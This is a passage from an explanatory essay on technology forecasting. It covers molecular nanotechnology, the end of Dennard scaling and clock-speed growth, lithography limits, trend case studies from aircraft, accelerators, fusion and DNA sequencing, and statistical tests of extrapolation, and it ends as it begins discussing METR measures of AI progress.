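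Jones's six challenges mostly concern working machines, and the experiments hardly test them. Low temperature avoids his problem with heat, since thermal wobble at 4 kelvin is about a ninth of that at room temperature. Problems with friction, motors and the supply of clean raw material don't arise, because the microscope's full-sized equipment moves the atoms and the vacuum chamber keeps out contaminants.

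The new evidence on the stability of parts is mixed. The two-carbon units stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 kelvin. But when Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the remaining atoms sometimes rearranged into new pairs, once during a scan. Jones had warned about such rearrangements, and a designer of small machine parts would have to predict each one.

### Why progress was slow

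Drexler published his first paper 45 years ago, and many supporters blame the scientific establishment for the slow progress since then. They argue that it feared disruption and steered money towards ordinary materials science. In *The slow road to digital matter* on Soft Machines, Jones gives two reasons to doubt this. Proving a Nobel laureate like Smalley wrong is a very good way to build a scientific career, so his disapproval should have attracted some challengers. The quarrel was also mainly American, and Jones asks why China didn't build the technology if it was easy.

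His reasons count against a deliberate blockade, but they don't rule out neglect. Scientists everywhere may have avoided a project that had no obvious customer and wasn't expected to produce results for decades. The CBN papers make neglect a more plausible explanation than it was. Freitas and Merkle's early budget was small. With money from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company, and dozens of colleagues, they have now helped to demonstrate several of the reactions critics wanted to see. The silicon surface and its hydrogen layer had been familiar since the 1990s. But money wasn't the only change, because the team also used quantum-chemistry software written for graphics chips, which researchers didn't have in 2003.

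Neglect may explain why the first steps came so late, but much remains to be done because the work is difficult. A large, well-equipped team has produced a four-atom chain in conditions that few laboratories can create. Getting from there to a self-sufficient factory would require progress on error rates, machine size and the range of reactions at the same time. More money would help with each, but nobody knows how much it would take.

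Jones prefers the explanation that Drexler drew the wrong lessons from biology, because methods closer to those of living cells have had more success. In DNA nanotechnology, which the chemist Ned Seeman founded, researchers design the sequences of DNA strands so that matching stretches stick together and hold the strands in a planned shape. Billions of copies form at once in a test tube. Chemists have also made molecular motors, for which Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in chemistry. The lipid nanoparticles in Covid-19 vaccines, which grew out of years of work on delivering cancer drugs, assemble themselves around the mRNA.

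All of these rely on molecules assembling themselves, which solves the throughput problem of the 2-kilogram microscope because nobody has to position each part. But the designer gives up most of the choice of material. DNA structures are made of DNA, and a fatty capsule can't serve as a gear or a cutting tool. Jones describes DNA nanotechnology as successful within a restricted range of materials, and notes that it and the molecular motors have reached laboratory demonstrations but not mass use.

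Their success therefore supports Jones on which route was easier, but it doesn't show that the route through hard, dry materials was a mistake. Researchers working on soft materials could also sell small improvements, such as a slightly better drug capsule, to large existing industries. Drexler's 1981 plan began with proteins in water, so the soft methods also cover part of the path he first proposed. Neither approach has gone from soft machines, or from a microscope, to small hard machines that can make more of their own kind.

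## How chip progress continued after one kind of scaling ended

For thirty years until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors were also faster, and processor clock speeds rose with the number of transistors on a chip. Clock speeds then almost stopped rising, near 4 gigahertz (GHz, or billions of cycles a second), while transistor counts kept growing. Whether chip progress "hit a wall" therefore depends on whether it is measured by clock speed or by transistor count.

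### Why smaller transistors ran faster

A transistor on a chip is a switch. A voltage on its gate lets current flow through a channel of silicon underneath, and a thin insulating layer separates the two. In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out what happens when designers divide all the transistor's lengths and voltages by the same factor, k. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) goes through the argument, which starts from the power that each unit of chip area uses:

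P = N × C × V² × f

N is the number of transistors per unit area and f is the clock speed. V is the supply voltage, and C is the capacitance, the charge a transistor has to move for each volt. After the shrink, k² times as many transistors fit in the same area. Capacitance falls by k because the wires are shorter, and V² falls by k². Each transistor switches k times faster, so the clock speed can rise by k. Altogether, power per unit area changes by

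k² × (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1

so it stays the same. With the usual k of 1.4, each generation of chips had twice as many transistors, running 40 percent faster, for the same power and at about the same cost. This is Dennard scaling.

Real chips ran hotter than the rule implies. In the late 1980s and early 1990s manufacturers held the supply at 5 volts so that chips would work with other equipment. Designers also raised clock speeds faster than the transistors alone allowed. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) splits the doubling of clock speed in each generation into two factors of 1.4, one from faster transistors and the other from designs that did less work in each clock cycle. By 2001 designers could do little more to reduce the work per cycle, because a cycle can't get much shorter than the time a signal needs to pass through about fifteen simple gates.

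### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor never switches off completely. Below a gate voltage called the threshold, the current drops steeply, but some still leaks through. The steepness of the drop depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size. According to *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006), changing the threshold of a hot chip by about 100 millivolts changes the leakage tenfold. If designers lower the supply voltage, they have to lower the threshold too, or the transistor slows down. Lowering the threshold by 200 millivolts would multiply the leakage by about a hundred.

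Chips reached this point in the 90-nanometre generation, with a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts. Leakage had become a significant part of the total power, and reducing the voltages any further would have made a chip of the same performance use more power. If V stays constant and designers still raise the clock speed by k, power per unit area changes by

k² × (1/k) × 1 × k = k²

It doubles with every generation. Dennard and colleagues projected a fourfold rise in two generations, which they called a severe cooling challenge.

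A second leak appeared at about the same time. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains that electrons can tunnel through the insulating layer when it is less than about seven atoms thick. In 2006 Dennard and colleagues thought the layer could get no thinner without a better insulator. In 2007 chipmakers introduced one based on hafnium, which works as well in a thicker layer. It fixed the tunnelling but not the leakage below the threshold, which comes from the electrons' thermal energy. The surest remedy for that leakage is to run the chip cold, which Dennard's team considered.

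Specialists expected this because they understood the physics of the switch. The 1974 paper had already stated that leakage below the threshold would not shrink with everything else, and a 1995 paper that Dennard co-wrote projected that both leaks would stay manageable up to 2004, the last year it covered. They could not have predicted the change from clock speeds, which were still rising steeply in 2001.

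### The 10 GHz forecasts

In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's architecture chief, predicted that the processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 GHz. He was right about the transistors, but desktop processors in 2010 still ran at less than 4 GHz.

He had a reason to make a bold forecast. In 1989 Intel had used twenty years of data to forecast a clock speed of just over 250 megahertz in 2000, which turned out to be several times too low. He also showed in his talk that power would become prohibitive if the trends continued, and The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reported his warning that chips would be as hot as nuclear reactors by the end of the decade. He listed the remedies, including several processors on one chip, but still extended the clock-speed curve.

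Many others made the same mistake. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* predicted clock speeds of 8 to 10 GHz within five years. An Intel spokesman, quoted in bit-tech's *Marketing blunders of our time*, said the Pentium 4 design could reach 10 GHz in its lifetime. More than 800 people contributed to the industry's official 2001 roadmap, and its clock speed forecasts were still much too high, even though they assumed that growth would slow.

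| Forecast | Year forecast | Predicted clock speed | Desktop processors that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel in 1989, quoted by Gelsinger | 2000 | Over 0.25 GHz | 1.5 GHz |
| AnandTech | 2005 | 8–10 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2001 roadmap, in Kahng | 2010 | 11.5 GHz | Under 4 GHz |
| Gelsinger | 2010 | 20–30 GHz | Under 4 GHz |
| 2001 roadmap, in Kahng | 2016 | 28.8 GHz | About 4 GHz |

The roadmap's figures depended on a supply voltage of 0.4 volts by 2016, and on engineers tolerating a thousandfold increase in leakage. The voltage stayed much closer to 1 volt. Clock speeds had levelled off by 2006, and *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World* (2006), by the AMD engineer Sam Naffziger, gives power as the first explanation. Twenty years later the fastest desktop processors reach about 6 GHz in short bursts.

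### More cores, special-purpose chips and new transistors

Chipmakers still got twice as many transistors in each generation, and they began to use them for extra processors, or cores. Gelsinger had explained this choice with a rule of thumb from his colleague Fred Pollack. Doubling the area of a processor makes it only about 1.4 times as fast, whereas two separate processors in that doubled area can do up to twice the work of one. In a 2004 keynote, Intel called the move to dual-core and multi-core processors an "inflection point" for the whole industry.

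Multiple cores also let designers trade speed for power. Dennard and colleagues calculated that, with a modest cut in voltage, a chip two generations later could run four times as many processors on the same total power, each 32 percent faster. The chip would do about 5.3 times as much work in total, about a third less than the eight times that the old scaling would have given.

The catch is that someone has to divide the work among the cores. If a share s of a program must run in sequence, n cores speed it up by

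1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

When s is 10 percent, 16 cores make the program 6.4 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times faster. Word processors and most other office software gained little from extra cores, but neural networks gained a great deal, because training and running them mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip can do thousands of those multiplications at once.

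Specialised hardware also saves energy. A general-purpose processor uses much of its energy to fetch and schedule instructions. A chip that applies one operation to many numbers avoids most of that energy use. In 2001, Gelsinger recommended such special-purpose circuits for speech and image recognition. Graphics processors, originally built to draw video games, turned out to suit neural networks, and later versions added circuits designed for them. AI chips save more energy by using numbers with 16, 8 or even 4 binary digits (bits) instead of 32.

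Manufacturers changed the transistor's shape to control leakage. In the older flat design, the gate covered only the top of the channel. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (Always Be Curious, 2026) describes three later designs. In the 2010s, manufacturers turned the channel into an upright fin with the gate on three sides. The newest chips use a stack of thin sheets that the gate surrounds completely, which gives it more control over the current. The third design, planned for the early 2030s, puts one transistor on top of another.

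### Why forecasts of lithography's limits failed

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting the image of a pattern onto light-sensitive material, a process called lithography. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, studied why experts had been predicting the end of the optical version since 1977. They had a sound formula for the smallest feature a machine can print:

smallest feature = c × wavelength / aperture

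The aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and c depends on the lens, the light-sensitive material and how well the factory controls the process. The experts assumed a shortest practical wavelength of 240 nanometres, a largest aperture of 0.167 and a c of 1. Those values give 1,440 nanometres, and the experts expected X-rays or electron beams to take over below that size.

The aperture of 0.167 looked like physics, but it came from a habit of the factories. An image stays sharp only over a small depth, which is

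depth = 0.5 × wavelength / aperture²

When c is 1, the depth divided by the feature size is 0.5/aperture. Factories wanted a depth three times the feature size, which required an aperture of about 0.167. The leading machines of the day also used mirrors that could hardly go beyond that aperture, and the experts thought lens-making was too mature to improve much.

All these assumptions failed within a few years. A new type of machine used lenses instead of mirrors, and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon made lenses far larger than anyone had expected. Factories learned to work with a depth of focus equal to the feature size, which allowed a numerical aperture of 0.5. Better materials and process control reduced c.

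| | 1977 forecast | Early 1990s | Extreme ultraviolet, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 240 nm | 240 nm | 13.5 nm |
| Aperture | 0.167 | Up to 0.5 | 0.33 or 0.55 |
| c | 1 | 0.8 in factories | About 0.32 |
| Smallest feature | 1,440 nm | About 380 nm | 13 or 8 nm |

By 1994 the experts had moved the limit to 200 nanometres and expected a replacement within three or four years, which also proved wrong. Manufacturers eventually printed lines about 20 nanometres wide by using light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and exposing the same layer several times. IBM alone had put more than a billion dollars into X-ray lithography, which never replaced the optical kind. The successor was extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). IRDS (2020), a later edition of the industry roadmap, notes that EUV had been on such roadmaps since 2001 before it reached high-volume production. The delay did little harm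 because the old method kept improving.

Both the lithography forecast and the leakage warning used correct physics. But engineers could change every quantity on the right-hand side of the lithography formula, and the forecasters had wrongly assumed that the 1977 values were permanent. Transistor leakage, by contrast, depends on the thermal energy of electrons, which engineers cannot change without cooling the chip. When a technology is said to be near its limit, it helps to ask which numbers in the calculation are constants of nature and which describe current practice.

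### The 2006 projection after twenty years

In 2006, the National Research Council committee projected that feature sizes, then 90 nanometres, would halve every five years. We now have twenty years of data to test that projection. Four halvings give 90/16, or about 5.6 nanometres, for 2026.

The half-pitch is a better measure for checking this than product names. It is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires, which is the width of a wire when wires and gaps are equal. Product names stopped matching real dimensions years ago, and nothing on the newest "2 nanometre" chips measures 2 nanometres. The 2026 roadmap from imec, a Belgian research centre that plans ahead for the industry, gives a wire pitch of 22 nanometres for this generation, according to Always Be Curious. Wccftech's *Sub-1nm process node technology won't arrive till 2034* reports 24 to 26 nanometres for current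 wiring. The half-pitch is therefore between 11 and 13 nanometres, about twice the projected figure.

On the committee's schedule, chips should have reached that size in 2020 or 2021, but the actual halving time since 2006 has been about seven years. The committee's error is modest for a twenty-year projection, and the industry's experts did worse over a shorter period. ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2.0* (2015) forecast a half-pitch of 6 nanometres for 2024.

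Printing fine lines is no longer the main obstacle to making chips smaller. Semiconductor Digest's *Imec achieves new milestones in single patterning High NA EUV lithography* reports that in 2025 imec printed lines with a half-pitch of 10 nanometres in one exposure on the newest EUV machines. Two exposures can print even finer lines, and IRDS called combining double exposure with EUV "a question of cost, not feasibility". But narrower wires conduct less well. Dennard and colleagues had already pointed out that copper resists current much more strongly once a wire is so narrow that electrons keep hitting its sides.

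If the half-pitch continued to halve every seven years, it would reach the size of an atom around 2060, rather than in the mid-2040s as the committee's rate implied. Even 2060 looks optimistic, because the imec roadmap has a wire pitch of 12 to 16 nanometres in about 2038. That is a half-pitch of 6 to 8 nanometres, which is still larger than the committee's figure for 2026.

### What it costs to continue

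Moore's law held because chip companies kept adding researchers. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Progress per researcher fell by about 7 percent a year, so it halved every ten years. Anyone who extrapolated Moore's law was therefore also assuming that research budgets would keep growing as they had.

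Equipment costs have risen even faster. Henderson reports that a lithography machine cost a few thousand dollars in the late 1960s and $2 million to $3 million in the early 1990s. The latest EUV machines cost more than $350 million. In 2001, Gelsinger put the price of a modern factory at well over $2 billion, and a leading-edge one now costs about ten times that. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete at this level.

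The industry can afford to keep improving chips because customers keep buying better ones, and lately because AI companies pay so much for them. Chipmakers are therefore approaching a barrier that is partly financial, and they have already slowed down. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, from Tom's Hardware, says manufacturers now introduce a new generation about every three years, with smaller improvements in between.

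### Density, cost and AI chips in 2026

Density still rises, but much more slowly than under classic scaling, when it doubled with each generation. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its 2-nanometre generation in 2025. A typical mix of circuits is 1.15 times as dense as in the previous generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*, and the next step adds only 7 to 10 percent. Memory is harder to shrink than logic. The memory cells in one of TSMC's 3-nanometre processes were no smaller than those in the 5-nanometre generation, according to a post on SemiWiki, though the 2-nanometre generation has shrunk them again.

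The distance between neighbouring transistor gates has almost stopped falling. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* reports an industry white paper's forecast that it would level off at 24 nanometres. The distance is now about 48 nanometres, and imec expects it to stay at 42 for several years after 2030. So experts have been too pessimistic about lithography and too optimistic about clock speeds and gate spacing.

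Future gains in density will come mainly from shortening the standard blocks of circuitry and stacking transistors. In imec's roadmap, the basic unit of area for these blocks shrinks from 48 × 132 nanometres now to 39 × 50 in 2038. That is a 3.2-fold gain in density over twelve years, or a doubling about every seven, whereas Moore's law in its usual form would give a 64-fold gain. The roadmap is a plan, and earlier ones were too optimistic about these same dimensions.

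Cost per transistor has probably stopped falling at the leading edge. If a new process fits 15 percent more transistors on each silicon wafer, each transistor gets cheaper only if the wafer's price rises by less than 15 percent. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but press reports have put the increase for the 2-nanometre generation at 10 to 50 percent. With 15 percent more transistors per wafer, each transistor would be somewhere between 4 percent cheaper and 30 percent more expensive. For decades, falling cost per transistor was the main economic reason to shrink chips. Customers now pay for lower power and higher speed. TSMC says an improved version of its 2-nanometre process uses 36 percent less power than its 3-nanometre predecessor at the same speed.

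AI chips have improved faster than the transistors in them. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that their performance per dollar grew by about 30 percent a year and their performance per watt by about 40 percent, doubling roughly every 2.6 and 2 years respectively. Nvidia's published specifications show a similar pattern, with performance per watt almost tripling between the A100 of 2020 and the B200 of 2024. The A100 performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 400 watts, and the B200 performs about 2,250 trillion on 1,000 watts. The B200 draws more power partly because it joins two large pieces of silicon in one package.

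Heat is therefore a problem again, as it was in 2004. Packages that hold several chips already use kilowatts, and Tom's Hardware points out that stacked transistors will be harder to cool because they produce more heat in the same area. Designers can still improve the way chips move data, which now takes much of the time and energy. But they can't repeat all of the recent gains. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers greatly reduced the time and energy each operation takes, and only a few bits are left to remove.

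## Trends that stopped and trends that moved to a new technology

When Dennard scaling ended, transistor counts kept rising but clock speeds did not. In other technologies too, some trends have continued and others have stopped. Aircraft speed, accelerator energy, fusion performance and the cost of reading DNA all improved for decades, until further progress required a new kind of machine. Their different outcomes help explain why some trends survive such a change, but four cases are too few to show how often this happens.

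### Aircraft speed

In April 1939 a piston-engined German Messerschmitt flew at 469 mph. By 2017 the straight-line record for piston aircraft in level flight was 532 mph, a gain of 13 percent in 78 years. The overall speed record kept rising because air forces had switched to jets. In 1945 a British jet set the first official post-war record, at 606 mph.

The steepest gains came a decade later, when designers built jets for supersonic flight. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 raised the record from 822 to 1,132 mph, which AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* counts as 19 years of progress in one step. The record had risen by an average of 16 mph a year before that flight, and it rose by 129 mph a year from then until 1965. AI Impacts (2019) found that growth in land speed records also accelerated around the arrival of jet-powered vehicles, from 1.8 to 164 mph a year.

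The Lockheed YF-12A reached 2,070 mph in 1965. The SR-71, a closely related spy plane, reached 2,193 mph in July 1976, when officials wanted some records for the US bicentennial, according to Woolen's *Mission Possible*. No crewed jet has officially flown faster since. A forecaster who extended the fast trend from 1965 would have expected about 9,900 mph by 2026. Extending the slow trend from 1955 would have given about 1,960 mph, which is only 11 percent too low, even though this forecast would have missed both the surge and the halt.

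*Facing the Heat Barrier*, a NASA history (Heppenheimer, 2007), describes the SR-71's engines as afterburning turbojets, which compress air with spinning blades and burn extra fuel in the exhaust. Astral Codex Ten instead credits the last generation of record-breakers to ramjets, which use the aircraft's own speed to compress the incoming air. The confusion may arise because, above Mach 2 (twice the speed of sound), the SR-71's engines sent some of the compressed air straight to the afterburner and worked partly like ramjets. No turbojet has served at Mach 4, so the record stopped near the limit of turbojets, and no successor technology took over.

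Heat made a successor to the SR-71 expensive. At Mach 3 most of the SR-71's skin was hotter than 500°F, so Lockheed had to build the plane from titanium instead of aluminium. A ramjet test vehicle, the X-7, broke up from heating in 1958 after passing Mach 4.3. Faster flight was still possible. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, carried a pilot to 4,519 mph in 1967, and a small uncrewed craft with an advanced ramjet later flew at Mach 9.65 after a rocket brought it up to speed.

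In the 1950s, policy makers planned for fighters and bombers whose speed might increase "without limit", as Heppenheimer puts it. But missiles could deliver warheads faster than any bomber, and satellites could take photographs without risking a pilot. 19FortyFive's *New York to London in 114 Minutes Flat* attributes the SR-71's retirement to its high costs and the rise of spy satellites. Heppenheimer likewise blames the lack of money for faster air-breathing engines on competition from rockets.

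The US military may now be returning as a customer. Trevithick (2026) reports in *High-Speed Aircraft Startup Hermeus Joins Forces With Northrop Grumman* that an uncrewed Hermeus jet broke the sound barrier in May. The company hopes its next version will exceed Mach 2, which jet fighters reached in 1958.

### Particle accelerators

Physicists study matter by smashing particles together, and higher energies reveal smaller structures. Palmer, in *High Energy Colliders*, puts the growth in accelerator energy at about 33-fold per decade over six decades. That figure refers to the energy a beam would need to produce the same collision by hitting a stationary target. For two protons that meet head-on with a combined energy E, the equivalent beam energy is about

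E² / 2m

where m is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, 0.94 GeV (billion electronvolts). Because E is squared, a 33-fold rise in equivalent energy is only about a sixfold rise in the energy of the collision itself. *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* argues that even this overstates the progress, since the ability to make discoveries depends on the logarithm of the energy. By that measure, decades of exponential growth were steady, linear progress.

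*Collider Experiment* describes the trend in accelerator energy as an envelope curve in which each type of accelerator levelled off fairly quickly. In the early 1950s, specialists thought that ring-shaped machines would stop at about 10 GeV, because the beam spread out and needed enormous magnets around it. In 1952, physicists found that magnets could keep a beam narrow by squeezing it in alternating directions. Later machines collided two beams instead of firing one at a stationary target, and used superconducting magnets, whose coils carry current without resistance.

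These ideas also made collision energy cheaper. *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018) compares two machines at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. The cost per GeV, adjusted for inflation, fell from 60 million Swiss francs for the Proton Synchrotron of 1959 to 0.3 million for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) of 2008. But the LHC's design energy was about 2,000 times higher, so the whole machine cost roughly ten times as much.

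*Considerations On Energy Frontier Colliders After LHC* (2017) dates the slowdown in collider energy growth to the early 1990s. The Tevatron, near Chicago, had reached 1.8 TeV (trillion electronvolts) in the late 1980s. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the partly built Superconducting Super Collider after its estimated cost passed $10 billion. If energies had kept growing at the old rate, the leading collider would now reach around 1,600 TeV. The LHC reaches 13.6 TeV, and no higher-energy collider is under construction.

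Extrapolating a trend can give a reasonable date but a price that is far too high. *The International Linear Collider* (2007) recounts that in 1954 the physicist Enrico Fermi extended the trend in accelerator energy to imagine a ring around the Earth that would produce 3 TeV collisions in 1994 and cost $170 billion. The Large Hadron Collider passed 3 TeV in 2010 with a 27-kilometre ring, for a small fraction of that price. Fermi had assumed a stationary target and the magnets of his day.

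Physicists have designs for larger colliders, so the present barrier is mainly cost. *Ultimate Colliders* (2023) assumes that society will pay at most three times the cost of the LHC. It suggests that above a reasonable price, the chance of approval falls with the square or cube of the cost, so doubling the price would divide the chance by four to eight. The exponent comes from real-estate sale prices and is only a rough guide.

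### Fusion

Fusion reactors have to keep a gas of hydrogen nuclei hot and dense for long enough that the nuclei fuse. Researchers often summarise progress with the triple product:

density × temperature × confinement time

Confinement time measures how quickly the gas loses its heat. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) compiles the published results and warns that such measures are only one of many factors in whether a fusion plant could be commercially viable.

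The best-studied design is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber that holds the gas with magnetic fields. Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 update, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, gives a triple product of 2.0 × 10^16 for the Soviet T-3 in 1969 and 7.9 × 10^20 for the American TFTR in 1995. The triple product thus rose 40,000-fold, doubling about every 20 months, which is faster than Moore's law.

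No tokamak has beaten TFTR's figure in more than thirty years. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, is meant to reach 7.4 × 10^21, about nine times higher. At the old rate of improvement, a tokamak would have reached that level around 2000. Wurzel and Hsu list ITER's result for 2039.

Tokamaks had improved partly by getting bigger, and the next size up was too expensive for most national programmes. Governments first discussed ITER in 1985 but didn't sign the agreement to build it until 2006. The European machine JET was used to pursue other goals. In 2023 it released a record 69 megajoules of fusion energy in one experiment, with a triple product well below TFTR's. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, hopes to use stronger superconducting magnets to avoid building a bigger machine. Its much smaller tokamak, SPARC, has a projected triple product of about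 6 × 10^21 in 2027. If SPARC reaches that value, the trend will have resumed after a 32-year gap.

Laser fusion advanced during that gap. The National Ignition Facility in California uses lasers to crush a tiny fuel capsule. In December 2022 a shot there released 1.5 times as much fusion energy as the lasers delivered, and one in April 2025 released 4.13 times as much. The lasers use roughly a hundred times more electricity than they deliver as light, so this is still far from a power plant. The triple product falls in the facility's best shots because the stronger burn blows the fuel apart sooner, so a forecaster who followed only that measure would have missed this major advance.

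### DNA sequencing

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of sequencing at the centres it funds. The cost of reading a human-sized genome fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to $7 million in October 2007, halving about every 20 months. It then fell to about $340,000 within a year, and to about $500 by May 2022. If the trend of the first six years had continued, the 2022 cost would have been about $14,000, or 27 times the actual cost.

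The sudden fall came when the centres changed machines. According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the figures up to October 2007 are for the Sanger method, which reads fragments of DNA in thin tubes, and those from January 2008 are for second-generation machines, which read very large numbers of fragments at once. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* also links the break to these machines. The first had gone on sale in 2005, so an attentive forecaster in 2007 could have known the old trend was about to become obsolete.

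At first the new machines read stretches of only 75 to 150 letters, against 500 to 600 for the older Sanger method, so centres had to cover the genome about 30 times instead of 6. They could put such short pieces in order because the Sanger method had already produced a complete human genome to compare them with. The figures after 2008 therefore cover a somewhat easier job than the earlier ones, and they leave out most data analysis. These differences are far too small to explain the fall in cost. The fall later slowed, and between late 2015 and 2022 the cost halved only about every five years.

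### Levelling off predicted too early

Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart of solar projections from the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report. Successive editions showed yearly installations levelling off, but installations kept growing. The agency bases its main scenario on governments' stated policies and doesn't call it a forecast, which excuses some of the error. But panels kept getting cheaper, and people increasingly bought them without the subsidies that had started the market.

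United Nations demographers made a similar mistake when they repeatedly projected that birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling. Their models assumed that very low fertility eventually stabilises or partly recovers, as it had in some European countries. South Korea's rate may finally have begun to rise, according to the essay, while Chile's and Colombia's are still falling.

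In both cases, the forecasters had found nothing that would stop the trend at that point. The accelerator builders who expected a limit of 10 GeV had a better argument, since they could name the obstacle, but they were wrong because somebody invented a way around it.

### Testing extrapolation on many technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested simple extrapolation on a much larger scale. They gathered 66 series of yearly costs, for products from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. For each series, they made forecasts from past dates by extending the average change over the previous five years up to twenty years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the real costs.

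Their model is a random walk with drift:

log(cost this year) = log(cost last year) + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change. A shock, such as a shortage or an invention, shifts the cost permanently, and later changes start from the new level. In the simplest version, the average squared error of a forecast grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from the accumulated shocks and the second from the error in the estimated slope. When τ equals m, the two are equal. Anyone who forecasts further ahead than the data reach back should therefore worry mostly about having the wrong slope.

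Real squared errors were about twice as large as this because shocks tended to come in runs. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for these runs, the model matched the growth of the errors well. The table applies their corrected formula to solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10 percent a year over 33 years.

| Years ahead | Central forecast, as a share of today's price | Range with about a two-in-three chance |
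|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 78–105% |
| 5 | 61% | 38–97% |
| 10 | 37% | 18–76% |
| 20 | 14% | 4–43% |

Solar panels cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013. For 2024, the same calculation gives a central forecast of 27 cents and a 95 percent range from about 6 cents to $1.25. The actual price was around 10 cents. The forecast correctly predicted a fall, and the price was within the range, but a range that wide would not have been much use to someone planning a factory.

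Forecasts improved when Farmer and Lafond used more history, up to the 16 years they could test properly, which suggests most of these trends were fairly stable. But when they forecast more than about eleven years ahead, real progress tended to be somewhat slower than predicted, although few series were long enough to test this. Technologies that improved faster also had more erratic costs, so forecasts based on steep trends need a wider margin of error.

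Later work compared this method with Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. An earlier test, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), had found Wright's law slightly more accurate than extrapolation over time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. They are hard to tell apart as long as production grows exponentially, because they then predict the same curve. They differ when customers stop buying, because Wright's law then predicts that costs will stop falling.

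### What the samples leave out

Farmer and Lafond chose their series mainly because the data were available, so 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals and only four are computer hardware. Many of the chemical series end in 1972, when the Boston Consulting Group published the book they come from. The test therefore doesn't cover what happened to those trends when oil prices quadrupled soon afterwards.

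The 13 series they dropped include US nuclear power, which became more expensive. They were open about dropping these series because they wanted to study technologies that improve, but they used each complete series to decide which to keep. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave nuclear power out. For several decades, expert forecasts of its cost in the US were too low by a factor of about three.

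The largest omission is every technology that never produced a series of cost data. Costs can't be tracked until somebody makes the product, so the sample has no molecular assemblers or fusion power plants. Results from such samples show how large a forecaster's error is likely to be for a technology that has already been improving for several years, but not how likely a proposed technology is to get that far.

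The sample also measures costs, whereas aircraft speed and accelerator energy are records of maximum performance. A record advances only if someone pays for a machine that can beat it. A product's cost can keep falling after its performance stops improving, because manufacturers still find cheaper ways to make it.

### What went with survival

| Step | Was a successor working? | Who would pay? | Result |
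|---|---|---|---|
| Propellers to jets, 1940s | Yes, jets were in service by 1944 | Air forces | The record rose faster |
| Crewed jets beyond Mach 3.3 | Only rocket planes launched from bombers | Nobody, once missiles and satellites did the work | No record since 1976 |
| New accelerator types, 1950s to 1980s | Yes, repeatedly | Governments | The trend continued |
| Colliders beyond the LHC | Designs only | No one so far | Slow growth since the early 1990s |
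| Tokamaks beyond TFTR | Designs only | Governments, slowly | No record since 1995 |
| Second-generation DNA sequencing | Yes, on sale by 2005 | Genome centres | Costs fell faster |

Physical limits allowed further improvement in all six cases. A trend needs that room to continue, as processor clock speeds show, but the room was not enough by itself. The trends that survived also had a working successor technology and a customer for the next step. Six cases are too few to show which of these two matters more, and they are connected, because customers rarely pay for a successor that nobody has demonstrated.

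Whether a successor technology works is easier to check in advance than whether customers will want it. Customers pay for a result and may find another way to get it. The US government, the main customer for faster aircraft, wanted photographs of Soviet territory, and its satellites had been returning film from orbit since 1960. The aircraft speed record was still climbing steeply in 1965, and nobody could have told from the record alone that the government was already buying satellites.

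## Whether measured AI progress is levelling off

Both main measures of AI capability were still rising in late 2026, and both have risen faster since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Even so, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued in February 2026 that growth had already passed its fastest point. New models soon exceeded the maximum predicted by their simplest curve. But curve fitting is weak evidence about whether progress is slowing, and a real slowdown could go undetected for many months.

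### The latest figures

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the doubling time for METR's time horizon has shortened from 207 days (about seven months) in METR's first paper to about 129 days for the period after 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 104 to 158 days. The time horizon grows 3.4-fold a year at the old rate and sevenfold at the new one.

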